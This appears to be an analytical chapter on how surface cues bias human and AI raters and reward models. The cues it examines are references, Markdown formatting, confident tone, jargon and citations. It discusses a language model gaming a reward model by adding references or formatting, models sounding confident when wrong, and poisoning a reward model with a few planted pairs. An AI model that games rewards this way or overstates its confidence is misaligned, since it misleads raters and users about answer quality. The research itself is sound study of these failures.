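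Raters' thinking habits may matter as well as their knowledge. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people inclined to reflective thinking rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when other cues suggested the outcome was fairly certain. A reflective rater might therefore take "probably" as a sign of expertise in a football forecast but of ignorance in an answer about which metal corrodes.

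Time pressure makes people less able to weigh arguments, and a task that seems unimportant makes them less motivated to do so. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing (1994)*, when the task mattered little, the credibility of the source alone determined people's attitudes, whether the arguments were strong or weak. When the task mattered and the message was clear, the content could override the source. But a cue can also bias how people interpret the content, even when they read carefully. This is a particular risk when the content is ambiguous, as a half-understood technical answer is likely to be.

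Feedback makes the clearest difference in the experiments by Sah and colleagues, who measured how far students moved from their first estimate towards an adviser's. Without feedback, students moved 93% of the way on average if the adviser was confident and 60% if not, and the adviser's accuracy had no effect. When students got free feedback after each photograph, accuracy had a large effect, confidence had no reliable effect, and students rated advisers who were confident but wrong as the least credible.

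Students in Price and Stone's experiments preferred confidence even though they learnt how the stocks had done. Sah and colleagues point out that those students had no money at stake and that the gap in confidence was much smaller, so the overconfidence may have gone unnoticed. Dropping "probably" from an answer is also a small change in confidence. An annotator usually moves on to the next comparison without learning which answer was right, and this is closest to the condition in which confidence had the strongest effect.

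### Whether the rater has made a mistake

A rater who uses a valid cue is arguably not making a mistake. In the original set of 1,000 answers, 75% was the right estimate for an answer with a reference, and a rater who ignored references would have judged less accurately. Raters who use this shortcut may also care about the truth, since a concern for accuracy can drive heuristic as well as systematic processing (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012).

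The objection is correct about those first judgements, but the 75% holds only while nobody adds references to get a better rating, and the raters' votes create a reason to do so. Suppose a rater compares two answers, only one of which has a reference and only one of which is correct. With the original figures, the answer with the reference is correct six times out of seven, so voting for it is sensible. Once a reward model has learnt from such votes, the language model can raise its score by adding a reference to every answer, which is usually easier than getting more answers right. If it does, references no longer help raters identify correct answers, even if the raters were perfectly calibrated when they voted.

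Raters would start to make mistakes only afterwards, if they kept the old estimates. Spence's employer revises its estimates after seeing what new staff can do, but raters seldom learn which answers were correct. Many of their habits also come from reading books and articles written by people, where a reference may still indicate correctness as well as it used to. The 95% figure is only an illustration, and how far training changes the cues in a model's answers has to be measured.

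Checking could keep some cues informative. If enough raters opened the references and rejected answers whose sources did not support them, a false reference would lower an answer's score, while a genuine one would not. That would restore the difference in cost that Spence's theory requires. But under the assumptions above, a rater whose estimate has already risen to 75% has no reason to open the reference. A rater can test a confident tone only by checking the answer itself.

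## Markdown formatting

Formatting looks more like a pure surface feature than any other cue. Headings, lists, bold type and emojis contain no claims and give a rater nothing to check, unlike a reference, which the rater can open. A program can also strip them from an answer without changing a word. Raters tend to choose formatted answers, but it is much less clear why.

### Which formats win

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the chosen and rejected answers in four preference datasets. The votes came from people on Chatbot Arena in one dataset and from GPT-4, then a common stand-in for human raters, in two others. Both people and GPT-4 favoured longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure", and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

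The evidence on how Markdown affects human raters is weak, because the answers they compared also differed in other ways. The answers Arena users chose averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for those they rejected, so the chosen answers had more room for lists and bold type. They may also have been better answers.

For a cleaner test, Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained one of these features, removed only that feature, and gave both versions to GPT-4 and six smaller models that judge answers. They made 200 pairs for each feature. A judge that ignored formatting would pick the formatted version about half the time. These are the results for five of the seven judges, with a tie counting as half a win:

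| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

A second table in the same paper implies 71% for GPT-4 and lists. All five judges favored bold type, but they differed sharply on emojis. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that was retrained to remove several other biases. The retraining weakened its preference for bold type and strengthened its preference for lists.

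Bold type could reverse GPT-4's preference. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both gave about 148.5 metres. GPT-4 preferred the slightly more rigorous answer, but switched to the other when the researchers put parts of it in bold.

All these judges were AI models, and most are now out of date. Zhang and colleagues did not show the matched pairs to people, so we can't know from the experiment how a person would have voted on them.

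### From a few biased examples to a formatted model

Zhang and colleagues then measured how little data it takes to bias a reward model toward formatting. They started from a data set that GPT-4 had rated, removed the answers with bold type or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then trained other reward models on the same data plus a few matched pairs in which the formatted version was always labeled as better.

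Without the extra pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the extra pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold type, the rate rose from 57.5% to 61% and then 88%. The data set had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14% was at most 100 pairs.

So few examples were probably enough because the rest of the data contained no formatted answers to contradict them, and because only the formatting could explain the choice within each added pair. Ordinary preference data also contain formatted answers that lose, so a hundred pairs might have less effect there.

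The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, and a reward model biased towards bold type and lists. As n grew, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The language model itself had not changed, so the increase came from the reward model selecting more of the formatted answers it already wrote.

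Training had a larger effect. For this experiment they used a version of the model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning and rarely used bold type. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), either in one pass or in three rounds, with the model writing new answers for the reward model to rank in each round. They also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

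| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | School maths score | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| DPO, one pass | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6 | 64.0 |

Three rounds of DPO doubled the use of lists and raised the share of answers with bold type from almost zero to more than a quarter, while the maths score rose a little and the programming score stayed about the same. Repeated rounds matter because when a model starts using more bold type, the reward model has more answers with bold type to select from in the next round.

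The same three rounds raised the model's win rate from 10.2% to 33.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers to general requests. The win rate is corrected for length but not for bold type or lists, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect GPT-4's bias toward certain formatting.

The planted examples may not have been necessary to produce frequent bold type and lists. Zhang and colleagues compare their models with one that other researchers trained from the same starting point, using a reward model without deliberately added bias. The other researchers' model used bold type in 41.5% of answers and lists in 48.7%.

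They also found a fairly easy correction. Developers can train a reward model to give separate scores for quality and formatting, penalize it when the quality score rises or falls with the number of bold words or list items, and then use only the quality score. In the best version, the preference for bold type fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%. The reward model remained about as good at picking the better answer on a standard benchmark. Developers can therefore largely remove a preference for formatting once they know which features to count, although removing it does not show whether the preference was a mistake.

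### Style control on the Arena

In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked alongside much larger models on Chatbot Arena, which puzzled many people. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, the model had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, while its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests.

LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), introduced a statistical correction known as style control. (LMSYS was the research group behind the site.) The ordinary Arena ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula with one score for each model, where a reward model has one for each answer. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

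$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here β_A and β_B are the scores of the two models. The four z terms are the differences between the answers in length, lists, headers and bold type, and each γ is the fitted weight on that difference. If two answers have the same style, every z is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Ranking models by β therefore estimates which model would win if both wrote in the same style.

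Each z starts as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum. For lengths of 500 and 520 tokens that is 20/1020, or about 0.02. For 20 and 40 tokens it is 20/60, or 0.33, which makes sense because the second answer is twice as long as the first. LMSYS then rescaled these ratios so that the weights could be compared. It fitted the formula with all four features and with only some of them:

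| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models have equal scores and their answers differ only in length, by one rescaled unit, the longer answer wins 56% of the time. The same difference in lists alone gives a win rate of 50.8%, and the same difference in lists, headers and bold type together gives about 52%. By this measure, length mattered much more than markdown.

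The ranking still moved a good deal when LMSYS controlled for markdown. These are some of the changes in the overall ranking, in which models can share a place:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

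Claude 3 Opus gained two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone and eight when it controlled for markdown alone. A small weight on formatting can change the rank of a model whose formatting is far from average, especially where many models have nearly equal scores. On a subset of harder prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from joint second to joint first.

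In April 2025 the site, by then renamed LMArena, extended the formula to emojis and emotional tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a weight of −0.004 for emojis. This is practically zero, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people did not share GPT-4's preference for them. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, about the same as headers. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that lost places under the extended formula. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters.

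### The Arena in 2026 and its critics

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The version without style control became the default for search in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two terms added in May 2026 for contests that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat. One corrects for a tendency to vote for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies.

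Correcting a ranking for answer position is easier to defend than correcting it for markdown. The side of the screen an answer appears on doesn't affect its quality, so nothing is lost by correcting for it. But a numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, and correcting for markdown also removes that benefit from the ranking.

Critics have also made the opposite complaint, that the Arena rewards style too much. Zhang and colleagues argue that models can climb its ranking by exploiting formatting. In a blog post based on 140,000 Arena contests, Liu (2026) asks whether the site is "just a style test". Style control answers part of this complaint by adjusting for the features it counts. It has no term for a confident tone, technical vocabulary or a reference, so votes that a model gains from these still raise its score.

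### Why the votes do not reveal the reason

A list can win votes by making an answer easier to use, by looking neat, or by suggesting that the writer is careful and competent. Each vote counts the same whatever the reason for it, so the weight for lists cannot separate a real improvement in the answer from the appeal of neatness or raters' beliefs about the writer.

The weight for lists may also include the effects of other features. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the weight then included some of the effect of length. The weight for length can likewise include the effects of other features. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better, and warns that its analysis is observational for this reason.

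Refusals probably also distort the estimated effect of formatting. Because each model has its own score, the formula estimates the weight for lists from variation between prompts, such as whether a model does better when its answer has more lists than usual, rather than from differences between models. But a model's answer to a prompt might be short and plain because the model refused to help. If people vote against the refusal, the formula attributes part of the other answer's win to its length and formatting. LMSYS mentions that words typical of refusals could be added as a feature, but did not include them in this first version.

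Even if lists were the only cause of the extra votes, subtracting their effect could make the ranking worse. Suppose two models know equally much, but one writes instructions as numbered steps and the other writes them in a single block. People follow the steps with fewer mistakes and vote accordingly. Style control attributes those votes to the lists and ranks the models as equal, although the first is more useful. It also applies one average weight to all prompts, so a model that uses lists for recipes but not for condolence letters gets credit for this selective use only where it shows up in the model's score.

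Zhang and colleagues' evaluation of their correction for reward models has a similar limitation. Before testing the corrected models on the benchmark, they removed every pair in which only one answer had the formatting in question. This was a reasonable way to check whether the models could still judge content, but it could not have shown any loss from ignoring useful formatting.

### What would isolate the belief path

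An experiment could separate these effects by asking raters to choose between formatted and unformatted versions of the same answer. Some raters would also estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. Others would be told beforehand whether it is correct, so that formatting could not change their belief about it. If 60% of the uninformed raters chose the formatted version but only 54% of the informed ones did, the difference in log-odds would be 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25, a rough estimate of how much formatting affects preference by changing beliefs about correctness. The remaining 0.16 would come from usefulness and taste, which researchers could separate by timing how long people take to find a fact or follow an instruction.

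None of the studies above tested how formatting alone affects what people believe about an answer's quality. Zhang and colleagues held the words fixed but tested only AI judges. LMSYS had votes from people, but the answers differed in content, and it did not ask voters what they believed. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers and experts compare deliberately flawed answers. These raters sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical, but none of the flaws involved layout.

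The closest evidence is a pilot study of wording, in which readers seemed to find polished text clearer without trusting it much more. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 language technology researchers to compare passages from papers in their field with versions polished by GPT-3.5. The researchers judged clarity and trustworthiness separately, on scales from −2 to 2, with zero meaning no preference. The polished versions had an advantage of 0.44 in clarity but only 0.08 in trustworthiness, and the trustworthiness difference was not quite statistically significant.

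The same may not be true of formatting. The study changed the words and not the layout, its readers were experts, and its definition of trustworthiness included how clearly a text presents its arguments, though a clear argument can be wrong. A rater who knows nothing about pipes might infer more from a tidy list than an expert would. Reber and Schwarz's experiments on ease of reading make this plausible, but these studies don't show how much markdown affects ratings by changing raters' beliefs about quality.

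### Formatting as a sign of AI authorship

Readers can also take formatting as a sign that an AI system worked on a text. Miletić and Falk interviewed five of their participants afterwards, and most had tried to guess which passage an AI system had worked on. The signs they mentioned included repetitive vocabulary, sentences of similar length, the number of references and abbreviations, and formatting such as punctuation and bullet lists. They were not very sure of their guesses, and the researchers say these strategies had limited accuracy.

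The researchers had removed formatting indicators from the test passages, so the participants had probably learnt to associate bullet lists with AI elsewhere. Five interviews give little evidence of how common this association is. The participants spoke rather negatively about AI writing, although ratings across the whole study favoured the polished passages.

Still, the association between bullets and chatbots could reverse the effect of formatting for some readers. Readers once had reason to think that a colleague who sent a bulleted memo had put some effort into it. Someone who now suspects that a chatbot wrote the memo, and who distrusts chatbots, may believe it less because of the bullets. In likelihood-ratio terms, that reader thinks bullets are more common in wrong answers than in correct ones. Arena voters can't use bullets to tell whether a person wrote an answer, because both answers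 come from AI models.

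## Confident tone and technical vocabulary

Researchers have tested confident wording more directly than markdown. Several experiments changed how sure an answer sounded, then asked people how likely it was to be correct or whether it contained errors. These experiments come close to measuring how confident wording affects people's beliefs about quality. Researchers have studied technical vocabulary less, and the results conflict.

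### Missed errors in assertive answers

After their study of ten kinds of error, Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment on tone and vocabulary. Using hidden instructions, they told five language models to write authoritatively, as if the model knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar. In other instructions, they asked for long words and technical terms, as if from an expert, or short, simple words, as if for a child. The models also wrote answers without any of these instructions.

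Crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations on the resulting 1,500 answers. One group gave each answer an overall mark, a second looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the language was. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the answers really contained, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each side found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

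| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found errors in less than a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones. If the researchers' rates hold for all the answers, the workers missed the errors in at least 43% of the faulty cautious answers and at least 91% of the faulty assertive ones. The workers also thought the cautious answers were less accurate than those written without instructions, although the cautious answers were probably more accurate.

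The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was just over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on the task. Perhaps they looked up the hesitant statements and let the confident ones pass, as the earlier calculation about checking would predict. Hosking and colleagues do not report how often the workers looked facts up.

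Checking can't be the whole explanation, because the workers also missed errors that were visible on the page. They marked 1.2% of assertive answers as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. Without any instruction, the figures were much closer, at 3.2% and 5.1%. An assertive tone may create a good first impression that leads people to find fewer faults of any kind.

The first experiment provides some evidence for this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request. So a worker's general opinion of an answer may influence their beliefs about its facts, as well as the reverse. Workers could mark down a hesitant answer because it irritates them, and then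 think it inaccurate because they already dislike it.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The researchers themselves served as the experts. They expected tone to bias the workers, and they concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. If they spread their 300 examples evenly, each row of the table covers about 60 answers, so 12.5% and 24.6% are roughly 7 and 15 faulty answers.

The instructions also changed the content of the answers as well as the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe if told to be assertive, but if told to be cautious, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. That would explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not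 why the workers found more errors.

Perceived assertiveness correlated with the overall quality mark at 0.68, and perceived complexity at 0.53. These figures are weaker evidence than the error marks because good answers may sound more assertive. Workers were also asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, which makes some correlation with quality almost inevitable. The ratings of the two traits were not independent, since workers tended to rate answers in simple words as less assertive.

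Hosking and colleagues also found that Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. This suggests that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but they call the evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

### The same answer with a hedge in front

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *I'm Not Sure, But*, varying only the expression of doubt. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. One of the three groups saw answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, either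 in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but..."). The fourth group saw no AI answers.

| Group | Agreed with the AI answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

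First-person hedges lowered agreement, raised accuracy, and reduced people's confidence in the system's answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges moved all three measures in the same directions as first-person hedges did, but not by statistically significant amounts.

Kim and colleagues assigned hedges to questions at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedges probably helped by making people check. Within the group that saw first-person hedges, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Among people with no AI answers, the figure was 93%. Wrong answers still misled many people even when hedged in the first person. People who saw these answers were correct 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who never saw an AI answer.

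Of the three groups that saw AI answers, the group shown first-person hedges was the most accurate but the least willing to use the system (last column of the table). One participant in that group complained that the system was "very non-committal". This matters for training because, if people vote for the system they would rather use, their votes would count against the wording that helped them most. Kim and colleagues did not ask anyone to vote between answers.

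### What models know and what readers can tell

In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users do not normally see.

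The researchers measured how well the models' internal confidence and readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The confidence of readers, who saw only the models' ordinary explanations, scored between 0.59 and 0.60, and readers generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

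In a second experiment, the explanations opened with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. Each step up in stated certainty raised the readers' estimates for all three models. Longer explanations also raised the estimates, but did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of certainty.

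Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Readers also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but those answers did not improve. They could tell when to doubt the model, but did not know enough to find the right answer themselves. A rater comparing two answers only has to decide which one to doubt, so honest hedges might help raters more than they helped these participants.

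The models in that study were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Newer experiments suggest that readers have not become much better at judging answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people read chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, each shown with an indicator of high or low confidence. On average, they rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a small difference given that the ratings had a standard deviation of almost a point.

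*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested the effect of placing hedges on exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. The hedges reduced acceptance of wrong turns from 59% to 34% and hardly changed acceptance of correct turns. People's rating of the partner's confidence fell by 50 points, but their estimate of how likely it was to be correct fell by only 17, about a third as much. That 17-point drop is a direct measurement of Δb in the equation for the three paths, at about −0.17. It doesn't give the effect on a rating, because nobody has measured w, the value raters place on correctness, in the same experiment.

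When the AI partner itself chose where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on mistakes. Acceptance of those mistakes fell from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of the correct turns it had hedged fell from 87% to 49%. The overall differences suggest that a badly placed hedge can do as much harm as a well-placed one does good, but none of them was statistically significant.

### A plain statement sounds certain

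The second version of the pipe answer left out "probably" but did not add "certainly". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested whether that makes a difference. They showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an AI assistant's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". People then chose whether to rely on the assistant or look the answer up later.

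People chose to rely on the assistant nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. They relied on it almost as often after a plain opening such as "The answer is", also nearly 90% of the time, so a model can sound sure of every answer without saying that it is.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Someone might rely on an answer they doubt because looking it up is a nuisance. But looking things up took the same effort however the assistant worded its answer, so the wording must explain the difference between 90% and 10%.

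### Hedges in preference data

Zhou and colleagues also searched four preference data sets for expressions of certainty and doubt. Contrary to their expectation, they found that raters did not favour certainty.

| Kind of wording | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Expressions of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Confident and doubtful wording were both slightly more common in the rejected answers. When the two answers in a pair used different kinds of wording, raters chose doubtful answers 9% less often than plain ones, and they also chose confident answers less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters have no preference for certainty but are biased against doubt. Since people treat plain statements as certain, a model can avoid this penalty by leaving out expressions of doubt.

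The word "bias" may be too strong, because the comparison does not hold correctness fixed and an answer that expresses doubt is often a worse answer. Some of the doubtful answers may not have answered the question at all. One of the four data sets has "synthetic" in its name, so people may not have made all the choices. These small differences would appear if raters unfairly punished honest doubt, but also if they correctly rejected answers that were more likely to be wrong.

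### How much a confident tone tells a rater

Results from Zhou and colleagues can be used to estimate how well a confident tone predicted a correct answer in 2023. They asked nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 multiple-choice questions, and in most versions of the prompt told them to express how certain they were. Answers that expressed certainty were correct 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt. A confident answer therefore had about 2.4 times the odds of being correct (53/47 compared with 32/68). Given one confident answer and one doubtful answer, exactly one of which is right, a rater who always picked the confident one would be right 71% of the time.

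It made sense for raters to prefer confident answers, but people seem to trust them too much. Nearly half the confident answers were wrong, while people in the capital-city experiment relied on confident wording about 90% of the time.

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models and found that some matched confident and doubtful phrases to their accuracy almost perfectly, while others tended to sound more confident when they were wrong. They also cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its answers.

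In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged an author's age from a piece of writing and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Claude Fable 5 stated slightly higher confidence when it was right, with a correlation of 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 gave nearly the same figure every time, averaging 88. Stated confidence was a much better guide to which model was answering than to whether the answer was right. This is one narrow task, and a number is not the same as a tone of voice, but if the pattern also holds for tone, a rater on Arena who goes by confidence will mostly reward the models that always sound confident.

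Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of feedback. In a 50-round game, again about capital cities, 25 people per version found out after each round whether the assistant had been right. They earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When the assistant hedged only its wrong answers, people soon made the best choice almost every time.

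In another version, the assistant gave five wrong answers with complete confidence in the first 20 rounds. People made the right choice 76% of the time during those rounds and 86% afterwards, even though the assistant's tone now matched its accuracy. When the assistant instead hedged five correct answers, people did worse at first (66%) but recovered almost completely (98%). Unjustified confidence hurt people's choices for longer than unjustified doubt, partly because people also no longer knew how to interpret the assistant's hedges.

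### Long words and technical terms

Hosking and colleagues' results on vocabulary differ from their results on tone. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of the answers in simple words and 4.4% of those in complex words, which is not a significant difference. The researchers found errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the complex ones. The workers therefore missed more errors in the simple answers, the opposite of what we would expect if technical language were misleading them.

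Taken at face value, these figures also suggest that complex vocabulary is a weak cue to accuracy. The odds of being free of factual errors were 3.0 for simple answers and 4.4 for complex ones, a ratio of about 1.5. But each group had only about 60 answers, so the difference amounts to about four answers with errors. The model was also instructed to write the complex answers "as if you are an expert" and the simple ones as if talking to a child, which may have changed the content as well as the vocabulary.

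Even so, there are hints that vocabulary matters to people. The workers noticed repetition in only 3.2% of the complex answers, while the researchers found it in 15.2%, so something about the language made the repetition harder to notice. Answers that workers rated as complex, whatever the instruction behind them, also received slightly fewer error marks, though this could be because accurate answers tend to use more precise words.

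Earlier psychological research on technical language has produced mixed results. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of human behaviour made them more satisfying to people without expertise, especially when the explanations were bad. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, found a similar effect when he added a meaningless equation to research summaries. But Oppenheimer (2006) found that needlessly long words made readers think a writer was less intelligent. He attributed this to the text being harder to read.

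These results are compatible if readers distinguish between difficult words and signs of specialist knowledge. Writing "utilise" for "use" makes a sentence harder to read and gives no reason to think the writer knows any science. An equation, the name of a brain region or a term like "dielectric union" is also hard to read, but it suggests that the writer has studied something the reader hasn't.

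The three studies measured how satisfying an explanation was, how good a piece of research seemed and how intelligent its author was, but none directly measured whether raters believed what they read. A rater could think an answer comes from an intelligent writer and still doubt it. To find out whether jargon inflates belief, researchers would have to replace "insulating fitting" with "dielectric union" in otherwise identical answers and ask people how likely each answer is to be correct, as Steyvers and colleagues did for statements of certainty.

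### Whether "certainly" is a surface feature

Experimenters often treat confident wording as style. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses what it calls stylistic variants of a text, in which one version has "possibly" where another has "definitely". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes two scientific statements as making the same underlying claim and differing only in style, then asks people which is more confident. Yet its subtitle calls the change from one to the other a distortion, which suggests that confident wording, unlike a font, can alter what a text claims.

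An unwarranted "certainly" is a belief exploit whether exploits are classified by their effect on the text or on the rater, because it adds a false claim to the text and gives a false belief to the rater who trusts it. "The copper will certainly corrode first" makes a claim about pipes and a claim about probability, and the second can be false even when the first is true. A single answer seldom proves the probability claim false, since something that was 60% likely often happens, but a large number of answers can. Zhou and colleagues found that answers models expressed with certainty were wrong 47% of the time, which is too often for any reasonable meaning of "certain".

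Other expressions are harder to check. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. They also point out that speakers hedge to be polite, as in "you might have misunderstood this paragraph", so a hedge may not reflect real doubt. The wording also affects where people think the doubt comes from. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 21% of the people who saw "I'm not sure" attributed the uncertainty to limitations of the AI system, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear". The second group more often attributed it to conflicting sources or a difficult question.

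People read plain statements as confident ones, so if a model is 60% sure of a claim and states it without a qualifier such as "probably", most readers will get a false impression of its confidence. That confidence is implied by a convention about how people talk, so there is no particular word that a program could search for.

A technical term can lead a rater to infer expertise that the writer never claimed. "Dielectric union", for example, is the correct name of a real part, and a writer who uses it has not claimed to be a plumber. Even if jargon were just as common in wrong answers as in right ones, that would not make any individual term false. Judged by the text alone, jargon is therefore a surface feature, and it may not be an exploit at all, since a reader who wants to buy the part needs to know its name.

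A developer can count how often a model's explicit statements of certainty turn out to be right and train the model to use them accordingly. Removing tone from the comparison altogether, as style control does with lists and bold type, is much harder because confidence has no natural baseline equivalent to an answer without markdown. *Critical or Compliant?* uses words such as "likely" for its neutral version, while Zhou and colleagues found that people treat an answer with no such words as certain, so deleting every expression of confidence and doubt from two answers would make both sound sure.

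## Citations, including irrelevant and fabricated ones

A citation points to something outside the answer, unlike bullet points, a firm tone or technical terms. A reader can take it as a sign that someone who knows the subject has made the same claim. The reader can also check the answer by opening the source and comparing the two. The first use can discourage the second, because a reader who is reassured by a citation has less reason to open the source.

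### What a citation can point to

Suppose an answer claims that copper corrodes first when it touches steel, and gives a link after the claim. Someone who opens the link could find any of the following:

| Kind of citation | What the reader finds |
|---|---|
| Supporting | A page with the same claim |
| Irrelevant | A page about something else, such as pipe insulation |
| Contradicting | A page explaining that the steel corrodes first |
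| Nonexistent | No page at all |

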